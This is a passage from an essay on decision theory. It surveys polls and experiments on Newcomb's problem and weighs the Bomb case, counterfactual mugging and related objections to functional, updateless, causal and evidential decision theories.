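Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, reports that of 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

Outside philosophy, most people who have answered Newcomb's problem prefer one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) describes three older polls. In 1974 Martin Gardner presented an argument for each answer in *Scientific American*, and 652 readers wrote in with their choice. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979 with 19 participants, and Shafir and Tversky ran another in 1992 with 40. An earlier LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, adds figures from PhilPapers' 2009 survey and a 2012 poll of the forum's readers. The table leaves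 out everyone who chose neither answer.

| Group | One box | Two boxes | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 483 | 169 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 17 | 2 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 198 | 292 | 40% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 8 | 19 | 30% |
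| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 726 | 78 | 90% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 334 | 418 | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 10 | 35 | 22% |

In the 2009 survey, one-boxing was less common among faculty than among undergraduates, and less common still among specialists. Studying the arguments may persuade people to take both boxes, or people who already favour two boxes may be more likely to become decision theorists, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. LessWrong readers are also a selected group. As the post's author acknowledges, nearly everything on the forum about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Theists in the 2009 survey were slightly more likely than atheists to take one box, although belief in God has no obvious bearing on the problem.

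### Experiments with non-philosophers

Some of Gardner's readers may have thought that their choice could influence the earlier prediction, in which case taking one box would be the right choice under CDT too. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out. After a series of prisoner's dilemmas, they told participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of the people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. By the evidential formula, Box B alone was worth 230 points (0.92 × 250) and both boxes were worth 62.5 (20 + 0.17 × 250).

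Most participants took only Box B. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the contents without believing that they can. But these choices can hardly count as considered judgements. Neal notes that the points were worth only about a dollar, that the program did not exist, and that participants answered dozens of questions in about 40 minutes.

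Shafir and Tversky also found that some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, even though they would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. They suggested that some people one-box for the same reason. An evidential theorist need not find this pattern irrational, though. Once an agent knows the other player's choice, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it, so EDT can recommend cooperating before she finds out and defecting afterwards.

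For their first experiment, Greene and colleagues recruited 343 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In their version of the problem, a game-show host offers the participant $1,000, which she may take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without error has already predicted her answer. If it predicted that she would refuse, $1 million went into her bank account before the show. Refusing corresponds to taking one box in the standard version.

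Participants answered two comprehension questions about what they would receive if the machine correctly predicted a refusal and if it correctly predicted an acceptance. The researchers excluded 244 people who failed these questions, similar questions about another story, or checks on whether they were following instructions. Of the remaining 99, 84 (85%) refused the money.

For the second experiment, they recruited 320 people through a similar site, Prolific. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about people before they arrive and bases its prediction on that. They also expanded the comprehension test to cover cases in which the machine is wrong. After excluding 228 people, they had 92 left, and this time 61 of them (66%) took the $1,000.

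Greene and colleagues suspect that the extra questions had a larger effect than the extra sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had also described how their program worked and most of their participants still took one box. When two things almost always go together, people may treat one as the cause of the other without consciously believing that it is. Working out what happens when the machine is wrong would remind them that their choice can't change whether the money is there.

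This explanation fits the results, but the researchers changed the website, the story and the questions all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The longer test may also have pushed participants towards two-boxing, because working out the payoffs for wrong predictions makes it easier to notice the dominance argument for that choice. In both experiments, the researchers also excluded 71% of the people they recruited.

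The participants who took the $1,000 do not seem to have shared the causal theorist's reasons. Joyce holds that a two-boxer can wish to learn that she took one box, since she would then almost certainly be rich, and still be right to take both. Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking after a hard night out, unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Because the machine was so reliable, they were preferring news of gaining $1,000 to news of gaining a million. Perhaps they just wanted to stand by the answer they had just given.

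The researchers also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general. Many people would rather have a pain in the past than in the future, and two-boxers similarly disregard a prediction because it has already been made. But two-boxers were no more likely than one-boxers to prefer having their pains in the past and their pleasures in the future (38% compared with 42% in the second experiment).

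These results weaken a simple argument for EDT: most people take one box, doing so expresses an evidential intuition, and a theory should respect intuitions most people have. Whether most people take one box seems to depend on how they are asked. Greene and colleagues go further and say that people's judgements agree with CDT, because people take one box when they assume their choice can affect the money and two when they don't. Their experiments don't establish this, because participants were never asked whether they assumed it.

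### Different predictors and different prizes

People who give opposite verdicts may have different cases in mind. The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whom Greene and colleagues discuss, argues that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should give at least a small probability, c, to the hypothesis that her choice affects what is in the opaque box. If it does, taking one box gains her $999,000. If it doesn't, taking one box costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box whenever

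c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

that is, whenever c is above 0.001. So a one-boxer may be following CDT while slightly doubting the story. Ninan adds that people lack the one-boxing intuition in medical cases with the same structure, such as the smoking lesion, which would be odd if the intuition were really evidential.

The usual telling also leaves out how the predictor works. Neal lists 13 conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, several of which people seldom state, and argues that the right answer depends on the method of prediction. Suppose the predictor sorts people by facts such as education and place of birth. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of participants belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then predicts correctly for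 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers.

Under the evidential formula, taking one box is worth $770,000 against this predictor and taking both is worth $231,000. But a participant who pictures this predictor knows that her thoughts in front of the boxes played no part in the prediction. Neal hopes everyone will see that she should take both. Neal favours taking one box only if the predictor simulates her thoughts.

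A two-boxer who imagines a predictor that sorts people and a one-boxer who imagines one that simulates them might therefore agree about both cases once someone described them fully. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because a follower of EDT who doesn't know how her own group tends to choose will also take one box against the sorting predictor. Neal hopes that concrete detail will change such people's minds, and researchers could test this by describing different predictors to different participants.

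People also differ over how accurate the predictor must be before they would take only one box. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take just one. If the predictor is 90% accurate, a participant may suspect that she is among the tenth of people it can't predict, but at 99.99% that is much less plausible.

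The size of the prize may also matter. In the comments on the earlier LessWrong post, one reader said they would take one box for a million dollars. Another asked what they would do if the box might hold only $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times out of 1,000. The first reader chose two boxes, then reconsidered and chose one. Neither theory explains the hesitation. CDT recommends two boxes at both prizes, and EDT recommends one, since even at $1,500 it favours one box if the predictor is right more than five times in six.

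A large prize also gives someone who is unsure about decision theory a reason to hedge. Suppose she gives EDT a probability of 10% and CDT 90%, and the predictor is 99% accurate. If she weights each theory's valuation by its probability, taking one box gains her 0.1 × $979,000 = $97,900 and costs her 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. She will take one box even though she thinks two-boxing is probably rational, so we can't infer from her choice which option she considers rational. But hedging probably doesn't explain the majority on LessWrong, where 77% of respondents to another poll were at least 80% confident in one-boxing.

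### What disagreement does to a verdict

Two people who understand the same case, know the same arguments and still disagree each have some reason to trust their own verdict less. To estimate roughly how much less, assume that philosophers are equally likely to find the right answer whether it is one box or two. Of those who chose in 2020, 56% took two boxes, so their accuracy is either 56% or 44%. Even if it is 56%, one philosopher's verdict should raise an undecided listener's confidence in that answer only from 50% to 56%. A philosopher with no reason to think she judges better than her colleagues should give her own verdict about the same weight.

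Counting votes doesn't settle whether one-boxing or two-boxing is right. If the philosophers had judged independently, each with a 56% chance of being right, a lead of 84 votes would mean that two-boxing is almost certainly correct. The same reasoning about LessWrong readers would favour one-boxing just as strongly. Members of each group have read the same authors and heard the same arguments, so hundreds of votes may reflect only a few independent judgements.

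Disagreement matters less when one side has understood the case better. If someone takes one box because she thinks the predictor can see the future, a two-boxer who knows that the story rules this out can set her answer aside. Decision theorists know the arguments best and might claim a similar advantage, but this helps only if the arguments that persuaded them are good. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which favours one-boxing, calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong" and treats their answers as a mark against the field. To show that it understands the case better, a group needs to identify a mistake that both sides would recognise, such as forgetting that the predictor has already filled the boxes.

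If the two sides have imagined different cases, their verdicts may not conflict. Neither verdict counts against a theory until the critic has said which case it is about and worked out what the theory recommends in that case.

### Familiar choices

Even if everyone agreed about Newcomb's problem, we could still ask where their confidence came from. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985) that intuitions about familiar choices cannot settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because both theories recommend the same options in those cases.

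One person might learn to do whatever goes with good results, and another to do whatever causes them. Both would study for exams and see a dentist, and both would benefit equally, so experience would give neither a reason to adopt the other's habit. If they then had strong but opposite intuitions about Newcomb's problem, each would be relying on a habit that experience had never tested in that kind of case.

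Eells's reply about the smoker's craving suggests that ordinary life offers few examples that could teach the difference. Such an example must involve an act that remains evidence of something it doesn't cause, even after the agent has considered everything else she knows. Turning a barometer's needle by hand to bring on fine weather doesn't meet this condition, because a needle that someone has moved is no longer evidence of the weather. Nobody does this, but EDT doesn't recommend it either.

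Horwich still thinks there are grounds for rejecting the causal approach. He objects that it is more complex than the evidential one, implies that in some situations every possible act is irrational, has an arbitrary bias about time, and separates what one ought to do from what one ought to hope for. A reader could assess these objections without having any feelings about predictors. The charge of time bias looks answerable, since CDT disregards the past only because present acts don't affect it, and would take the past into account if present acts did affect it.

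Joyce defends the distinction between what to do and what to hope you have done. Joyce thinks it explains why people feel torn over Newcomb's problem, where taking one box is better news but taking both has better effects. Most of Greene and colleagues' participants hoped to learn that they had done whatever they had just chosen, which suggests that the distinction doesn't come naturally. It could still be correct, since people draw many correct distinctions only after being taught them.

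## The Bomb case and updateless theories

Informed people disagree about Newcomb's problem, so a critic of FDT and UDT has a stronger argument with a case where these theories' recommendation looks wrong to nearly everyone. The best known such case is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

### The case and the principle behind it

In the case, called Bomb, an agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor left that box empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, the predictor explained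 that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT recommend Right, but FDT, as MacAskill reads it, recommends Left. If the agent's algorithm output Left, it would also have done so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. Since she is the last person in the universe, she has no ordinary reason to take Left, such as keeping up a reputation.

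MacAskill does not rely only on the feeling that Left is wrong. The argument also appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in, and certain how much utility each option would give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most. The argument then runs:

1. A correct decision theory never violates Guaranteed Payoffs.
2. In Bomb, the agent is certain that Left would kill her and that Right would cost her $100, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires Right.
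3. FDT recommends Left.
4. So FDT is not correct.

The principle gives a reason for the verdict, in DiGiovanni's sense. It is very close to the claim that one should prefer an act whose consequences would certainly be better, which is DiGiovanni's example of a reason that can convince without deeper support.

In response to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, MacAskill says that a similar principle could require only near certainty. The agent in Bomb needs much less than that to favor Right. If she values her life at $10 million, Right has the lower expected cost as long as the chance that the bomb is real is above $100 / $10,000,000, or one in 100,000.

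### The sum before and after seeing the bomb

An updateless agent works out what to do from her prior, before she has looked in the boxes. Suppose for now that she has only two policies to choose from, always taking Left and always taking Right. A trillion trillion is 10^24, so the predictor's error rate is 10^-24. If V is the value of the agent's life in dollars, the expected costs are:

- Always Left: 10^-24 × V
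- Always Right: $100

An agent who always takes Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor has made a mistake, while an agent who always takes Right pays $100 every time. Left is therefore cheaper on average unless V is more than $100 × 10^24 = $10^26, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

Once the agent has seen the bomb, she loses V by taking Left and $100 by taking Right, so Right is better if she values her life at more than $100. The dispute is over whether this calculation or the one from before she saw the bomb should guide her choice, not over the arithmetic of either. Guaranteed Payoffs assumes the answer, because it applies only if she treats what she has seen as settled. This doesn't make the principle false, but it gives anyone who already accepts UDT a reason to reject it.

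An agent that evaluates policies from its prior can still use evidence. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, tasted both kinds, and found that she prefers hummus. He objects that she would have to choose avocado if she maximised expected utility by her prior. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, answered in the comments on MacAskill's critique that an updateless agent evaluates policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "choose avocado regardless" even by the prior. Such policies usually lead to the same choices as updating. The choices differ when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens to her after another, and in Bomb the predictor creates that connection.

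### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, pointed out in another comment that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. This matters because the agent has a third policy, which is to take Right only if Left holds a bomb. The table gives the expected cost of each policy under two versions of the story.

| Policy | Simulation sees an empty left box | Simulation sees a bomb in the left box |
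|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 10^-24 × V | 10^-24 × V |
| Always Right | $100 | $100 |
| Left if empty, Right if bomb | 10^-24 × $100 | almost exactly $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the third policy is best, because the predictor sees the simulation take Left and leaves the box empty. If she makes a mistake and the agent finds a bomb, the agent takes Right and loses only $100. Under UDT, then, someone who sees the bomb should take Right, which is also MacAskill's view.

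The note causes a related difficulty. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT, pointed out that an agent could decide to do the opposite of whatever prediction the note gives. A predictor that always told such an agent its real prediction could not also be right nearly every time. The commenter concluded that, under most ways of filling in the story's missing details, FDT recommends Right to someone who reads that the bomb is there.

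Bomb as MacAskill wrote it does not clearly refute anything, but a small change fixes this. In a version posted in July 2026, the predictor specifically asked what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The right-hand column of the table covers this version, and always taking Left is by far the cheapest policy there. An updateless agent who sees the bomb therefore takes Left and burns, and defenders of updateless theories have to explain why this is acceptable.

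### How the agent came to be there

Demski's main reply is that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it. Demski calls this method the problem's "construction" and proposes judging agents by how well they do across all the situations it can lead to. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb, and she keeps her $100.

The rule is sensible as a check on whether a case is possible. If the predictor never made mistakes, an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb could never see one, and it would be unclear what a critic was asking about her. MacAskill avoids this by giving the predictor a tiny error rate. The case can then be fully constructed, so it passes Demski's test.

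The rule does not establish Demski's proposal about how to judge agents, because a critic can describe the whole history of a situation and still ask what the agent should do now. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that how an agent got into a situation generally has no bearing on what she should do in it. That is the opposite of Demski's view, and neither view follows from the description of the case.

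Demski also compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later used the same comparison. Another commenter, Vaniver, likened the complaint to calling people morons for boarding a plane that then crashed.

These comparisons show that a good policy can have a terrible result. But the gambler has already lost her money and the passengers can't leave the plane, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. A closer parallel is a passenger who got $100 off her ticket because the airline predicted that she would never use a parachute, and who stays in her seat as the plane goes down. Her policy was an excellent bet when she bought the ticket. The dispute is about whether she should stay in her seat, and comparing her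 to a gambler with no options left doesn't help settle it.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT* instead denies that the agent knows she will burn. If the simulation is faithful, the simulated agent sees the same bomb and the same note, so the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. The essay compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss and may take a box. On heads the box holds $10,000, and on tails it holds a $100 fine. Taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Asking whether she should take it if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because she doesn't know how it landed.

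The comparison is weaker than it seems, because uncertainty about whether she is the simulation supports taking Left only if the agent already expects to take Left. Suppose she cares about the real person whether or not she is that person. If she expects to take Right, then both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, and she should think it equally likely that she is either. Taking Left would then save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she isn't, so Right is better. If she expects to take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, so she can be nearly certain that she is the simulation, and Left is better. To choose between the two policies, she would have to compare them as if she had not yet seen the bomb, which is the updateless step that critics reject.

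A critic can also remove the uncertainty. One reader of the essay suggested a predictor who analyses the agent's brain without simulating her. FDT still seems to recommend Left, since the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is real. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the person outside.

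Dai had made much the same point about self-interest in 2019, and concluded that one version of MacAskill's objection works, at least for human beings. A selfish agent who might be the simulation can reason that if she is, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, she will burn if she takes Left. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't accommodate this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". In effect, it makes an agent care about her copies as much as about herself.

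Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but noted that she could object that she never did bind herself, and saw no answer to this unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken. The difficulty may not arise for an AI, because its designers choose its goals and Dai sees no sense in giving it selfish ones.

This removes only one source of the objection. Imagine an AI whose only goal is to deliver vaccines. Left holds a device that will destroy a thousand doses, and taking Right uses up one dose. The predictor studied the AI's code without running it, so the AI knows that it is not a simulation. The AI has no selfish values, but taking Left would still destroy 999 more doses than necessary. Someone who found Left absurd in the original case may well find it absurd here too.

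### Whether horror at burning is evidence

The vaccine case is less gruesome than Bomb and probably less persuasive. If so, some of Bomb's persuasiveness comes from features that have little to do with updating.

One possible reason to doubt the intuition about Bomb is that the probability involved is so small. A commenter on MacAskill's critique described a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. The commenter expected most people to refuse, although they accept far greater risks whenever they drive across town to save money. Every decision theory discussed here recommends pressing the button, so reluctance to press it is not evidence against FDT in particular.

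People who recoil from taking Left may also be relying on a doubt that the case rules out by stipulation but that any real agent, human or artificial, ought to have. If an agent intends to take Left and then sees a bomb there, either a one-in-10^24 event has occurred or she was misinformed about the predictor, and she has much better grounds for believing the second. Suppose she initially assigns probability d to the predictor merely tossing a coin, and values her life at V. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about d × 0.5 × V. If V is $10 million, this exceeds the $100 cost of taking Right once d is above one in 50,000, so an updateless agent with more doubt than that would take Right.

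The commenter who described the button suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, always taking Left costs $10 on average (0.01 × $1,000), and always taking Right costs $100. An updateless agent still takes Left, even when she can see the fine. Paying $1,000 when she could pay $100 still seems odd, but no longer monstrous.

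A gentler case can be better evidence against a decision theory than a horrifying one, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose someone gives FDT a probability of 0.5. She expects fear and disbelief to make Left seem wrong in Bomb whether or not FDT is true, so she puts the chance of that reaction at 0.95 if FDT is true and 0.99 if it is false. Having the reaction should then lower her probability for FDT only to 0.49. In the version with the fine, she might put the chances at 0.5 and 0.9, and the reaction, though milder, would lower her probability to 0.36.

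People's horror at burning is therefore poor evidence about what an AI should choose, since an AI need not share their fear, selfishness or difficulty reasoning about tiny probabilities. The idea that it is pointless to accept a larger loss when a smaller one is available doesn't depend on any of these traits, and it applies to anything with goals.

### Counterfactual mugging

The coin case that Dai used to explain updatelessness has low stakes and involves no predictor error. It comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which a predictor called Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs the agent $100.

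Guaranteed Payoffs therefore requires her to refuse, as CDT and EDT do. Half of all agents who would pay are asked to, so the loss here is not rare.

People's answers seem to depend on how the story is told. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people will agree to pay if Omega often makes such offers. But repetition changes the problem, because paying now may help the agent win $10,000 on a later toss, so CDT can also recommend paying. Willingness to pay in the repeated game is therefore not evidence that one should pay when the game is played only once.

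Vaniver's example is closer to an everyday bet. The agent wins $2 from a good predictor if she calls a coin correctly and owes it $1 if she doesn't, but the predictor will pay only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. Being willing to pay therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Suppose she loses. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar, so someone who follows that principle can't profit from this kind of bet. Many people would feel that she should pay, but this may be because they believe people should honour their bets. A causal theorist can share that belief by assigning negative utility to dishonesty.

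In a symmetrical variant proposed on LessWrong, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and one who always refuses gains nothing. This is the best case for updatelessness considered here, because nobody has to justify a loss in one outcome by pointing to gains in another. A causal theorist will still argue, as for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way is already fixed, so she is $100 better off refusing.

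### Blackmail for one dollar

Schwarz attacks FDT with a blackmail case. Someone has discovered an indiscretion that would ruin the agent if revealed, and demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks that she should obviously pay but that FDT tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer one of her options.

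FDT's recommendation depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly targets people who would refuse to pay, which Schwarz doesn't specify. Suppose that ruin would cost the victim $1 million, and that the blackmailer targets everyone he expects to pay and wrongly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs about $1, so refusing is better only if e is below one in a million. If the blackmailer makes that mistake once in a thousand times, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, and an updateless agent would pay the dollar. The case is therefore an objection to FDT only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily accurate, and then, as in Bomb, an agent who would refuse almost never faces the choice.

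Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation "insane" but concedes that this isn't much of an objection: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises." A reader brought up a reply that had circulated on LessWrong, that the person facing the demand might be only a hypothetical version of the agent. Schwarz answered that the person can be sure she is real and that nothing she does could make her hypothetical.

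The concession is accurate, and it also applies to Bomb. The agent starts from what she has observed under MacAskill's principle and from the prior under Demski's. Each principle rules out the other's verdict, so neither is neutral. However, people can have evidence without proof. Someone undecided between the two principles may find one more convincing, and may reasonably believe it for that reason.

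### Sacrifices that are not rare

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which updateless theorists can't reply, as they often do, that their theories would seldom require anyone to do anything terrible. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor, who is right 99.9% of the time, simulates each person to see whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor wakes those who would and leaves the others asleep.

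A person whose policy is to cut has a 99.9% chance of waking, compared with 0.1% for a person whose policy is to refuse. FDT therefore recommends cutting unless the leg matters nearly as much to her as her entire waking life. Thirty years later, almost everyone who follows FDT is awake and has to saw off the leg. The predictor made no mistake about them, and they aren't like unlucky gamblers, because they won the bet.

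The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, which updateless theorists like to cite. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 there. Once in town she is already safe, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the money. The researcher Stuart Armstrong used this case in a comment on MacAskill's critique to argue that Guaranteed Payoffs is unsound. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but gratitude or fairness could explain their verdict, because the driver saved her life and expects the money. Nobody gains anything from the severed leg. To test this explanation, one could ask people about a driver who rescues the hitchhiker only if he predicts that she will later burn $1,000 in private, and who will never know whether she does. If they no longer think she should give up the money, their original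 verdict gave updateless theories little support.

A second case from Bentham's Bulldog targets FDT in particular. One box contains $1,000, and the other contains $3,000 or nothing, depending on a prediction. One predictor checks whether the agent has a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes, and another simulates her. The two methods always yield the same prediction, yet FDT recommends taking both boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. Bentham's Bulldog finds it obvious that the choice shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent methods the predictor used. The essay illustrates this with a version in which both predictors send a signal and the first to arrive determines what is in the second box.

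FDT can give an answer in that version. A different output from the agent's algorithm would change the simulation but not the gene, so she should take one box if the simulator's signal has more than about a one-in-three chance of arriving first. Critics may find this strange, but CDT can have a similar implication. As Neal argued, an agent who can't tell whether she is the simulation may have a causal reason to take one box, but not when the predictor reads a gene. A follower of CDT who accepts Neal's point can't use this case against FDT without qualification.

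### Keeping a commitment

In July 2026, after the two sides had been repeating their verdicts on Bomb for seven years, a writer on LessWrong suggested that they were answering different questions. Everyone agrees that it can be useful to bind oneself in advance, for example to refuse a blackmailer who targets only those he expects to pay. The writer proposes a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to doing. "Commitment theory" would study what this commitment requires. It would make the same recommendations as FDT, but without claiming that they are rational. On this view, someone who takes Left in Bomb would be honoring her past self's commitment, though the result would be terrible for her and the choice perhaps irrational.

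The proposal has the advantage of avoiding a conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs. That principle is about rational choice, and under the proposal the theory makes no claims about rationality. The proposal also explains why sensible people might admire someone who took Left without wanting to follow her example.

The writer presents the great commitment as good by definition, which is doubtful. If the agent commits herself before the predictor examines her, the commitment helps to cause the prediction, and CDT recommends making it. If the predictor has already finished and left, a new commitment to take Left can't empty the box. It was once a good commitment to have, but that doesn't make it a good one to adopt now. The writer answers that this rarely matters in practice, because almost nobody has been predicted in enough detail before making the commitment. That is plausible for human beings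 but less so for an AI, since anyone who kept an earlier copy of its program could have studied that copy before the AI committed itself to anything.

A further difficulty arises when the agent faces the bomb. If the commitment has made her unable to take Right, she has no choice left for a decision theory to assess. If she can still take Right, she can ask whether to keep the commitment, and MacAskill and Demski will give her the same conflicting answers as before. The writer imagines her weeping, reaching for the right-hand box and finding that she can't betray her past self. The writer allows, though, that whether anyone could hold to such a principle is an empirical question, and doubts that the new framing can ultimately succeed, because explaining why Left is correct would still require claims about changing the past or about alternative realities.

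## Troubling recommendations of the causal and evidential theories

A critic who rejects FDT because of Bomb still needs some theory of rational choice, and CDT and EDT also make troubling recommendations. Like the objection to FDT, the objections to them rest on cases where the recommended act seems irrational. That impression is sometimes nearly all the critic has, though in other cases the critic can also show that the theory's followers will predictably lose money or violate a plausible principle.

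### The psychopath button

The philosopher Andy Egan published a well-known case against CDT in 2007. An agent can press a button that will kill every psychopath. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. She is confident that she isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button, although pressing it would not turn her into one.

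Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, assigns pressing a utility of 10 if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that she is a psychopath. Since pressing can't affect this, CDT values it at:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

This is better than doing nothing, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. But if she learned that she was going to press, she would have to conclude that she is probably a psychopath. If the probability rose to 95%, pressing would be worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85. EDT uses this figure and recommends leaving the button alone.

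Egan's objection rests mainly on the judgment that pressing the button is irrational. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) argues that the example adds nothing to the existing case against CDT, and that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, the button doesn't either. In both problems, CDT gives no weight to what an act reveals about something the act can't change. Someone who has already lowered her confidence in CDT because of Newcomb's problem should therefore not lower it much further because of the button.

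Some people would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but would not press the button. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, suggests that uncertainty about decision theory can make sense of such differences. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT, and weights each theory's expected value by her credence in it, as she might in Newcomb's problem. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−85) = −4, so she should not press. MacAskill uses this approach to explain why people would smoke in the lesion problem but not press the button. The explanation depends on the stakes, though. With the dollar figures that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the lesion problem, the same agent would also abstain from smoking.

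### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Some causal theorists deny that CDT recommends pressing. In James Joyce's version of this reply, which Soares and Levinstein (2017) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent should not act on her first calculation, because its result is evidence. When she sees that pressing looks better, she becomes more confident that she will press, and so more confident that she is a psychopath. She must then recalculate with her new beliefs, and keep doing so until they stop changing.

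With Schwarz's payoffs, they stop changing when she thinks there is a 10% chance that she is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, the same as doing nothing. Schwarz describes her as undecided, 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press.

Schwarz also doubts that a rational agent could be in Egan's situation. If pressing were rational and she knew she was rational, she would expect to press, so she could not be confident that she wasn't a psychopath. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* likewise argues that Egan's cases are not counterexamples to CDT.

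In a later book, Ahmed argues that causal theorists can't avoid the recommendation so easily. He compares Egan's button, A, with a button B that also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee. Pressing B is no evidence of being a psychopath, and it is better than doing nothing. Pressing A is better than pressing B because it has the same effect without the fee, so pressing A should also be better than doing nothing.

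Schwarz replies that these comparisons rely on different beliefs. If A and B are the only options, a follower of CDT expects to press A, infers that she is a psychopath, and values pressing A at −90. If she can choose only between A and doing nothing, she remains undecided and values pressing A at 0. Since the value of pressing A changes with the alternatives, Ahmed can't combine the comparisons. This seems right, so critics can't derive CDT's recommendation just by stipulating a 5% credence and doing one calculation.

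Joyce's reply doesn't entirely remove the objection. Once the agent's beliefs have settled, CDT rates pressing and doing nothing as equally good, and Joyce holds that the agent may do either, so someone who thinks it is irrational to press will still disagree.

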